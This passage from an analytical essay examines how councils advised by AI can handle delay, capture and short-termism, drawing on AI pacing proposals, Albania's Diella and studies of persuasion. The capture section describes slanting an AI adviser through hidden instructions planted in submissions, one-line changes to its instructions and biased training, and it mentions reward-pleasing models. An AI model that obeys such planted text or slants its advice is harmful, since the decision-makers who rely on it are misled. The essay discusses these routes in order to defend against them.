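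The case for this is that polls are slow, and that people's preferences on old questions reveal little about their preferences on new ones. A survey may show that most people in the basin support a 20% cut, but that doesn't help decide what to do when a company offers overnight to buy a tenth of the reservoir. A value such as "no household should run dry so that others can profit" applies to the offer directly. Edelman and colleagues add that countries that keep to the pace of human decisions may forgo many of AI's advantages and struggle to compete.

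The main objection concerns democratic legitimacy. The paper criticizes earlier proposals because their representatives extrapolate from past preferences, which leaves them unaccountable and treats preferences as fixed. Richer values and auditable reasons are meant to fix these problems. But the paper lists as an open question how such agents can stay democratically legitimate when they act too fast for people to oversee them in real time.

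That gap is large. An audit can show on Thursday that the representative misjudged the public on Monday, but by then the company has its permit. Farmers can also change their minds after hearing the city's case at a hearing, and last year's interviews can't reflect that.

Klingefjord's group found that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its output fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen. But the participants were judging how a chatbot should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Accepting that as fair is far from agreeing to let the same process make binding decisions about people's water supply.

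A council could get much of the benefit by giving the representative only the power to suspend. The representative could hold a permit or a water sale for 72 hours, with written reasons, and the members would then decide. Wrong suspensions would delay applicants by three days, and a company could try to trigger suspensions against its rivals, but these are smaller problems than a binding agreement that no person made.

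### Security breaches that take seconds

In computer security, some engineers argue that even the first response can't wait for a person. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a documented attack in which intruders using AI moved from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds, too fast for anyone to notice an alert, assess it, pass it on and cut off access. The paper proposes software that intercepts each action by an AI system, scores its risk, and permits, changes or blocks it within a tenth of a second. People would set the policies, thresholds and exceptions.

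The claim about the 27 seconds is convincing, but whether this design would stop such an attack is untested because nobody has built a prototype. The paper's estimates of how quickly the design would have caught past incidents are also theoretical.

The argument also doesn't carry over to most of what councils do. Blocking a login is usually easy to undo, and it happens so often that people can learn from the mistakes and adjust the rule. A drought takes months to develop, so people have time to decide. Even in this design, the software pauses ambiguous cases for human review. In the basin, the argument supports letting the dam's control system cut off an intruder at once and tell the engineer afterwards, but it doesn't support letting software settle the seasonal plan.

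### Slowing the thing governed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, and AI to the hobbits who try to rouse him. The devices described so far are meant to speed up political institutions, but another remedy is to slow down AI.

Councils can do this on a small scale. The invented council could stop issuing permits for new wells while it studies the aquifer. It could also bar its supplier from changing the adviser system between March and September, except for security fixes, so that members don't have to review a new version during a drought. It would then get no improvements until autumn.

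Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes something similar for the whole AI industry, as one of five principles for American legislation. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it, according to a passage quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The aim is to prevent AI models from building their successors, which then build theirs, without anybody understanding the result. Amodei rejects an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

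Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters expect these measures to gain less time than that suggests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the one they are waiting for. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that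 a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Both estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. If they are roughly right, the wait would be much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Four months would be enough for an agency to test a model thoroughly but would hardly help a legislature, since the EU took 38 months to adopt its AI Act.

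Lifland wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the 14 days more harshly. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 but should stop the car.

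The rules of a waiting period matter as much as its length. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the wait begin when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, so that nobody can replace the model unnoticed. Until the period ends, the company may use the model only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named model early for one specific incident, and a public body must then confirm or revoke the release. A council could adopt a similar exception for its own emergency powers, limiting both what the holder may do and for what purpose.

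### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford but startups can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reasoning: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He is right that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits cost 50 million a year, they take 0.5% of the revenue of a company that earns 10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns 100 million. Sacks also argues that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

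The plan's limited scope answers much of the objection. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a firm that adapts a small model for insurance claims would pay nothing. But this scope may widen, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen point out. Extending the rules to those models would bring back the costs that Sacks describes.

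The charge also fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators burden any company about to reach the frontier. The waiting period burdens the company with the strongest model most, and gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% after the announcement, so investors didn't seem to expect the plan to hurt the company, but one morning's trading is poor evidence of who would gain from a law.

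In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but raises the broader question of whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Good rules can come from an interested party, but somebody else should decide on the thresholds and exceptions. That means Congress, which would have to pass a speed limit for AI before the limit could give slow politics more time. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

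### Which device for which delay

A council that has kept a log of its lost weeks can look for its longest delay in the middle column.

| Device | Delay it shortens | Delay it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Decision lag, and implementation lag if the orders are ready | Recognition lag, if the forecast comes late |
| Veto window | Decision lag from waiting for a meeting and a vote | The window itself |
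| Silence procedure | Decision lag on matters nobody disputes | All bargaining, once one member objects |
| Delegation within a mandate | Decision lag from gathering all the members | Anything beyond the mandate |
| Package vote | Decision lag from bargaining | Assembling the package, and implementation |
| Emergency power with an expiry date | Decision lag in a sudden crisis | Recognition lag |
| Automatic review | Recognition lag for the council's own mistakes | The time until the review date |
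| AI representative that can only suspend | Decision lag when people have only seconds or minutes | The members' own decision |
| Automatic security enforcement | Decision and implementation lag for an intrusion | Human review of ambiguous cases |
| Waiting period for the thing governed | None, but it gives people more time for all three | Passing the rule that imposes the wait |

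## Keeping the council from being captured

Once a forecast of 0.22 triggers water restrictions in the invented river basin, a company that would lose from them can prevent them by keeping the forecast at 0.21, without persuading any of the nine members. Distorting one forecast manipulates one decision, but if the same interest can do it year after year, it has captured the council.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

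In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that covers them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few firms each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while its cost is spread over so many people that hardly any of them find the matter worth following. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, as did states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

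The invented river basin has the same imbalance. Suppose early restrictions cost 10 million, of which one irrigation company would bear 4 million. The restrictions would also save 20,000 households an expected 10 million in losses, or 500 each. Together the households have more at stake than the company, but the company can afford a lobbyist and a hydrologist, and no household would hire either to protect 500.

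Stigler also listed control over the entry of rivals among the favours an industry seeks. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking this control through the waiting period for AI models.

The theory makes it easy to see capture in any decision that an industry likes. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore say that an accuser must explain what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good.

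By this standard, the invented council is not captured if farmers at a hearing persuade it to wait. It is also not captured if a broken sensor lowers the forecast, or if a model has learned to give answers that please whoever scores it, because nobody intended either. The council should still fix these faults.

Outcomes alone will rarely prove capture. If the chance of a shortage averaged 0.3 and a slanted system estimated it at 0.2, the council would need about 137 years of outcomes to detect the difference by the statistical standard used in the override trial. So the evidence has to come from records of who changed what, when, and at whose request.

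### Five places to apply pressure

| Place | How the irrigation company could use it | Where a trace might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Members | It offers a member a well-paid job after the term ends | Declarations of interests, later employment |
| Secretariat | It gets staff to leave an unwelcome option out of the brief | Earlier drafts, records of meetings |
| Data | It under-reports how much water its wells pump | Satellite estimates, electricity bills for the pumps |
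| Supplier | It pays the supplier to train a model that forecasts too few shortages | A competing model's forecasts from the same data |
| Instructions | It gets somebody to add a line telling the model to stress the cost of restrictions | A dated log of every change |

The data include whatever people send to the council. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A submission to a public hearing could contain similar instructions, which council members reading a printed copy would not see.

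Changing the AI's instructions is probably the easiest way to capture the council, since it takes one sentence and no new data or training. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and then published them. Users noticed the change because the answers were absurd, but a sentence that lowered the stated cost of drought by a tenth would have been much harder to spot.

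### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has promoted AI as a remedy for corrupt officials. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama unveiled Diella, an avatar, as state minister for AI to oversee public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, but the government gave no details of how people would oversee the system or protect it from manipulation.

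Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal, where it helps people apply for documents. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that it was technically still a chatbot in February 2026. An IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. There appears to be no public record of Diella deciding a tender.

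However, Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a New York Times article, mentions a German think tank's finding that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with the government's own account. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, government experts had written 450 pages of specifications for an AI procurement system by May 2026 and the World Bank had raised no objection, but nobody had started building it. That system may not even be Diella, because Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understood that the state would buy a different AI system for tenders.

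The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), the agency behind Diella, runs Albania's digital government and buys much of its technology. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors say the two worked with a criminal group to control tenders and intimidate people (Tirana Times, *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution*, 2025).

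IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports further allegations, drawing on an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP. Prosecutors say the officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

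By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted them. Later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). In November the former director was still under investigation and had to stay in the country and report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. No court has ruled on the accusations. IntelliNews notes that the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

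The plan for AI in procurement continues, but it is late. According to Tirfax News, Rama had promised that a system built with Microsoft would be fully operational by the end of 2026. The economy minister now hopes to introduce AI by "autumn of next year", apparently 2027 (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). On 17 November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building. The same day, the public broadcaster's Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

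It is less clear how much the software will decide. Earlier in November Rama was aiming for procurement "entirely" through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. On 17 November he said that Diella would oversee the specifications, the spending limits and the evaluation of bids, but that people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Both statements can be true if the software does all the work and a committee signs the result. Rama described such an arrangement in an undated speech published by the Albanian Government, saying that a commission makes the final decision "based on all the information provided by Diella". Whoever builds and configures Diella would then have much of the real authority, even though the commission would have the right to decide.

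### Trusting the builders instead of the officials

Software can't be bribed, but the people who configure it might be. Suppose an AI system scores two bids. Bidder A gets 90 points for price and 60 for experience, and bidder B gets 70 and 85. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 78 to 76. If price counts for 50%, B wins by 77.5 to 75. A corrupt evaluator can favour B in one tender, but whoever sets the weights can favour firms like B in every tender that uses them, and Albania holds thousands of tenders a year.

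Moving trust to the builders can also reduce corruption if somebody independent checks them, because an auditor can inspect one set of weights far more easily than the private motives of several thousand officials.

Rama tells people who fear manipulation that every step will be auditable and that anyone can review the process by hand. Such a review would expose a forged document or a wrong sum, but not necessarily a biased weight, because a reviewer who repeats the calculation with the same 50% weight also gets B as the winner. The reviewer would have to ask who chose 50%, when they chose it, and whether they knew the bidders.

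Training data could carry old corruption into the new system even if no one changes the model's weights. Brojka points out that a model that learns from tenders won through hidden corruption will favour the same bidders again and make the result look legitimate. Albania changed its procurement law in 2024 to permit AI at several stages, but Brojka says the changes do not settle how the state will buy and monitor the system or who is liable when it goes wrong. Brojka also finds the claim that the system will reduce corruption unsubstantiated.

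If corruption falls, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed. By Rama's figures, the share of procedures negotiated directly, without a prior notice, dropped from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before the new system existed. The government has also moved tenders out of ministries into a central purchasing body, which may reduce corruption whatever software it uses.

Diella has apparently made no procurement decisions that anyone could have steered, so Albania's case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for a captured AI. But the case shows that the builder of an anti-corruption system needs as much scrutiny as the officials whose work the system takes over. A state company, Albanian Digital Solutions, now works alongside AKSHI, but this will help very little unless one of them checks the other's work.

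### Whether people resist a slanted adviser

Albania's human commission would protect the public only if its members noticed slanted advice or were not swayed by it. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and had each talk to a chatbot secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

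In one task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final allocation. Those with a slanted chatbot moved money towards the services its side favours, even when that side was not their own. In another task, participants gave opinions on little-known political topics and also moved towards the chatbot's position. People who reported knowing more about AI moved somewhat less, but the link was weak.

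In the experiment, the money was imaginary, and each mayor decided alone after a short chat, with no colleagues or voters to answer to. Council members hear from the same adviser system for years, and the experiment can't show what effect that has.

Slanted help with writing has a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that suggested text favouring one side changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift in experiments with more than 2,500 people, and warning participants about the bias did not reduce it. A council should therefore not rely on a disclaimer at the top of each brief, and it has another reason to keep members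 from using chatbots to write their reasons.

Much larger studies have measured deliberate persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when told how to argue. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims tended to be false. This is fairly useful to a secretariat, which can check a brief's facts more easily than its tone.

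The size of the effect depends on the setting. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

A small effect on each member can change the result of a close vote. Suppose each of the invented council's nine members has a 50% chance of voting for restrictions, so the chance of a majority for restrictions is also 50%. If a slanted brief lowers each member's chance to 45%, the chance of a majority falls to about 38%, assuming that members vote independently. A shared adviser is an attractive target because a slanted model can influence all nine members at once, while a lobbyist would have to work on them one by one.

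### Depending on a supplier

AI companies can also influence governments without slanting any model. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and nine companies managing the information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned status, meaning that officials defer to people they admire. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

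These counts measure how often experts mentioned each channel, not how far any of them has moved policy, but they still suggest where a council should look for capture. A supplier that helps choose which problems its product analyses is setting part of the agenda, even if it reports its forecasts honestly.

Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that governments are turning from regulators of AI companies into their customers and business partners. Britain has signed agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic to improve public services, and officials call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than "procurement". A government that relies on a company for its daily work may hesitate to fine it. This fear is reasonable, though Privacy International does not show that any government has treated a supplier leniently for this reason.

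A water council has no power to fine an AI company, so it should worry more about being unable to leave its supplier. If switching would cost the invented council 3 million in new software, training and testing, its present supplier can charge up to 3 million more than a rival before the council would save money by leaving. The supplier can also refuse to explain a forecast, knowing that the council would tolerate a lot before spending the 3 million. The council can reduce the cost of switching by owning its data, instructions and test cases, and by keeping them in formats that a competitor's system can read.

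### Safeguards and what they cost

A second model from another supplier can expose a slant that no council member would notice. A bribe to one supplier should not affect the other's forecast unless both use the same doctored data. A second model protects less well against unintentional errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

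Running the second model takes minutes, and the delay comes from resolving disagreements. Suppose the two forecasts are 0.18 and 0.4, on either side of the 0.22 trigger, and an outside hydrologist needs two days to find out why they differ. If delay costs 2 million a week, those two days cost about 0.6 million. If relying on the low forecast would wrongly block restrictions worth 8 million, the check is worth its cost when it has more than about a 7% chance of preventing that mistake. The council should write the rule for disagreements in advance, or members will pick whichever forecast suits them.

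Publishing the inputs and instructions adds no delay if it happens automatically. It would have revealed the slant in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, which came entirely from hidden instructions, but it can't reveal a slant that a supplier has trained into the model. There is little direct evidence that publication deters capture. Publication also helps people game the system, since a company that knows exactly how the model reads submissions can write one to suit it. Some inputs, such as a household's medical needs, have to stay private, so an independent auditor should be able to see them.

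The secretariat should not buy the system it runs. Staff who chose a supplier will find it awkward to report that the product is bad, and a supplier who wants the next contract will try to please them. Separating the two jobs is ordinary practice in accounting, but nobody seems to have tested it for AI advisers. It may delay each purchase by some months without delaying the council's decisions, such as how to respond to a drought. The harder problem is finding enough people who understand the technology to staff two offices.

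Some of the evidence on conflict-of-interest rules is discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Members with a stake in the supplier should therefore leave the room for the discussion and the vote, and a two-year ban on working for the supplier afterwards would make job offers less tempting. These rules take hardly any time, but they may exclude the people who know most. A farmers' representative who farms has an interest that everyone knows about, and should stay.

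Rotation makes it harder to build a corrupt relationship. Klaus Abbink tested this with a laboratory bribery game in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004). When partners changed each round, players offered smaller bribes and officials made fewer harmful decisions than when pairs stayed together. But newcomers know less, and a survey of American state legislatures by John Carey and colleagues (2006) found that term limits shifted influence to governors, and possibly to legislative staff. On an AI-advised council, that influence would probably go to the secretariat, which could also be captured. Replacing three of the nine members every two years would limit the loss of experience, and staff should rotate too.

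Choosing members by lot stops an interest group from picking its own candidates. If 10% of the basin's residents sided with the irrigation company, a random draw of nine people would give them a majority less than once in a thousand draws. But a lottery doesn't stop the company from courting members afterwards, and members without experience would depend more on the briefs. The participants who followed slanted chatbots were members of the public, much like the people a lottery would select.

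The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024), argues for using randomly chosen citizens to oversee those in power rather than make policy, because elites have less room to manipulate citizens who have a narrower task. In the basin, a panel of such citizens could meet once a year to read the log of instructions and question the supplier, without delaying any vote.

Lotteries can also choose what to audit. Brazil began drawing municipalities at random for federal audits in 2003, and *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2018) estimates that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. The invented council could draw ten of its 80 files each year and have outsiders trace them from the raw data to the vote. These audits would cost money, but they wouldn't delay decisions because they would take place afterward.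 Nobody in the secretariat would know beforehand which files to tidy up.

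## Countering short-termism

A council can keep out bribes and slanted models and still leave the basin short of water, because its members have reasons of their own to put this year first. Suppose restrictions in the invented basin would cost 10 million before an election, and the shortage would come after it. At a 0.4 chance of a shortage, restrictions avoid an expected 20 million of losses. Write w for the weight a member gives to losses after the election, where 1 means full value. That member votes for restrictions only if

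20w > 10

so later losses have to count for more than half their value. The lower the forecast, the less short-sightedness it takes to block action. At a 0.8 chance, a member can ignore almost three-quarters of the later losses and still vote for restrictions. At 0.22, ignoring a tenth of them is enough to tip the vote the other way.

Council members may give later losses less weight because voters reward relief more than prevention, because their terms end before the benefit arrives, or because people doubt that later governments will keep a promise. That doubt can be reasonable. Suppose there is only a 40% chance that the next council will keep the saved water in the reservoir instead of giving it away. The expected benefit then falls from 20 million to 8 million, and even a member who cares equally about all years should vote no. Urging that member to be more patient would not help, because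 the next council would be no more likely to keep the water.

### Voters who reward relief

The best-known evidence on voters comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They matched the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to estimate how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party.

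Raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote. A separate calculation, based on a 1% rise in relief nationwide, put the cost of each extra vote at about $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, gained the party no detectable votes. Yet a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle. Over its whole life it prevented about $15, assuming 4% interest and projects that lose 6% of their effect each year. The government still spent nearly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

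Despite the title, short-sightedness explains these results poorly. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They also rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to people, as with compensation for lost crops, and not when it was spent on things like clearing debris. They may prefer cheques to public works, or they may notice cheques more.

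In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do want prevention. In their survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would give prevention priority over relief and 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

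Survey respondents don't have to pay taxes for the policies they support, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved 9 of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to them, or 82%, compared with 75% of legislature-referred referendums in general. But with so few prevention referendums, the rate would have been 73% if one more had failed.

The two studies can be reconciled, because survey respondents were told what each governor had done, while real voters have to find out for themselves, and the news doesn't cover floods that never happened. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), on research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, similarly attributes opposition to preparedness to missing information and misconceptions, not to a lack of experience with disasters.

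If that is right, analysis can help a good deal. After each season, every household's water bill could show the outside hydrologist's estimate of how much the restrictions saved.

### Terms that end too soon

Better information has less effect on a member who will leave office before the benefit arrives. If that member counts losses after the election at 0.3 of their value, they vote for restrictions only when the chance of a shortage exceeds 0.67. A more accurate forecast may eventually show a chance that high, but probably late in the season.

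Argentine legislators have twice drawn lots for the length of their terms, which provides unusually clean evidence that term length matters. In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2011) found that legislators who drew longer terms worked harder, on measures such as attendance and the bills they introduced. They probably did so because they had more time to benefit from their work. But effort is only a rough measure of concern for the future, and longer terms also give voters fewer chances to remove bad legislators.

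Staggered terms avoid some of that trade-off. If only three of the invented council's nine members face voters in any year, the other six can supply the five votes that restrictions need. This works less well if the six belong to the same parties as the three. Adopting a trigger in the autumn also helps, because it commits members before the election season starts.

### Promises that later governments may break

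Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tested why citizens care less about later benefits. They asked 1,067 American adults about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system. The reform would raise taxes and cut pensions a little now to prevent larger tax increases and pension cuts later. Some people read that those larger changes were 5 years away, others 10 or 40.

On a scale from 0 to 100, support was about 10 points lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. Willingness to pay fell by 18 points among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, but the delay made no detectable difference among those who trusted it more.

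I would treat the finding about trust as suggestive, because it appeared clearly for only one of three questions about the reform and one of three measures of trust. In a later experiment in Finland, people were only slightly impatient, and trust made no difference to how they felt about waiting. Personal impatience does not seem to be the whole explanation either. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* found that patient people were more likely to support a local investment with delayed benefits, but this did not hold for more complex policies for the future.

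The Social Security experiment also varied the reform's annual return. For some participants it fell from about 15% to 2% as the wait grew longer, and for others it stayed the same. This made no difference to their answers. Because participants considered the length of the wait but ignored the return, a brief should state the return explicitly.

Later experiments tested what makes a promise believable. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods*, asked Americans about a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than when Congress would manage it. Putting the money in a separate account for a stated purpose also raised support for public investments. Handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to raise support.

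This suggests that the invented council should pay for new pipes with a charge that goes into an account reserved for pipes. A future legislature could still spend the money on something else, but it would have to do so openly. The council should not expect people to accept a sacrifice just because experts or an adviser system will manage the money.

### Who sets the discount rate

Members who want to be fair to later residents still have to decide how much a distant loss counts today. The usual method takes a loss L that is t years away and divides it:

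L / (1 + r)^t

Suppose the council could prevent the ruin of an aquifer, a loss of 1 billion in 50 years, by spending 200 million now. At a discount rate of 1%, that loss is worth about 608 million today, so the council should go ahead. At 5%, it is worth about 87 million, so the council should refuse. The break-even rate is about 3.3%.

Economists often build the rate from three parts, with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

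r = δ + ηg

The first part, δ, is how much less a benefit counts each year just because it comes later. The term g is growth in income per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth about 1% less to someone who is 1% richer.

Two famous studies of climate change used very different values. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government (2006) used 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used roughly 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5.5%. The lost billion is worth about 500 million today at Stern's rate and about 69 million at Nordhaus's.

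An adviser system can forecast growth, at least for a while. But no data can settle δ, which is about whether a child born in 2060 should count for less than one born today, and η is largely a judgement about how to weigh gains to rich and poor. If the software comes with a discount rate of 5% and nobody asks about it, the council has failed to make one of its most important decisions. Members should choose the rate themselves, and every long-term brief should show the result at a low and a high rate, and the rate at which the answer changes.

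A reasonable argument for a high discount rate is that the council could invest money now to cover a later loss. At 5% a year, 87 million invested today would grow to about a billion in 50 years. But this works only if the council actually invests the money and its successors leave it alone for all 50 years, and even then a billion might not be enough to restore something like an aquifer.

### Advice that learns only from quick results

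An AI adviser can be short-sighted even with a sensible discount rate. Suppose its supplier adjusts it every year according to how much local farmers earned that year. Pumping more groundwater raises their earnings by 3 million a year, so the system learns to recommend it. After 20 years the wells fail, at a cost of 100 million. The pumping has brought in only 60 million, a net loss of 40 million, but the system scored well in 19 of the 20 years.

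The supplier may not have intended the system to favour harvests over the aquifer. Harvests are measured every autumn, but depleting the aquifer causes no visible loss until it is too late. The council can include the water table in the system's score, so that a one-metre fall counts against the system in the year it happens. It should also ask which consequences the system has had no chance to learn from, because five years of results cannot show the supplier how to adjust the model for effects that take ten years to appear.

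### Forecasts from outside the government

Governments can also favour the present by making the future look better than it is. A finance minister who predicts high revenue can spend the money now and leave the shortfall to a successor. *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (Frankel 2011) found that official budget and growth forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average. The bias was larger in booms and for years further ahead. It was also larger in European countries subject to the EU's deficit limits, perhaps because an optimistic forecast is the easiest way to comply on paper.

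Since 2000, a budget rule in Chile has tied government spending to what the state would earn in normal times. Two of the key numbers come from experts instead of politicians. One panel estimates how far the economy is from its long-run trend, and another estimates the average price of copper, the main export, over the next ten years. As a hypothetical example, if copper sold for $4 a pound and the panel expected $3, the government would have to treat the revenue from the extra dollar as temporary and save it.

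The rule held during the copper boom of 2003 to 2008, despite strong pressure to spend. The panel judged that most of the price rise was temporary, and the budget surplus reached almost 9% of GDP. When the price fell and the recession came, the government had savings to spend. As Frankel recounts, President Michelle Bachelet had a low approval rating in June 2008, partly because people resented the saving. A year later, her approval rating was the highest of any president since the return of democracy, though she was lucky that the recession came before her term ended.

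Chile's record since then is less encouraging. Torres (2026) compares the government's deficit targets with the results, adjusted for the economy and copper. The deficit was 2.7% of GDP in 2023 against a target of 2.1%, and 3.3% in 2024 against 1.9%. In 2025 it was 3.7%, although the government had already loosened the target from 1.1% to 1.6%. The panels were still producing estimates for the 2026 budget, according to *Budget 2026* (Alonso, 2025).

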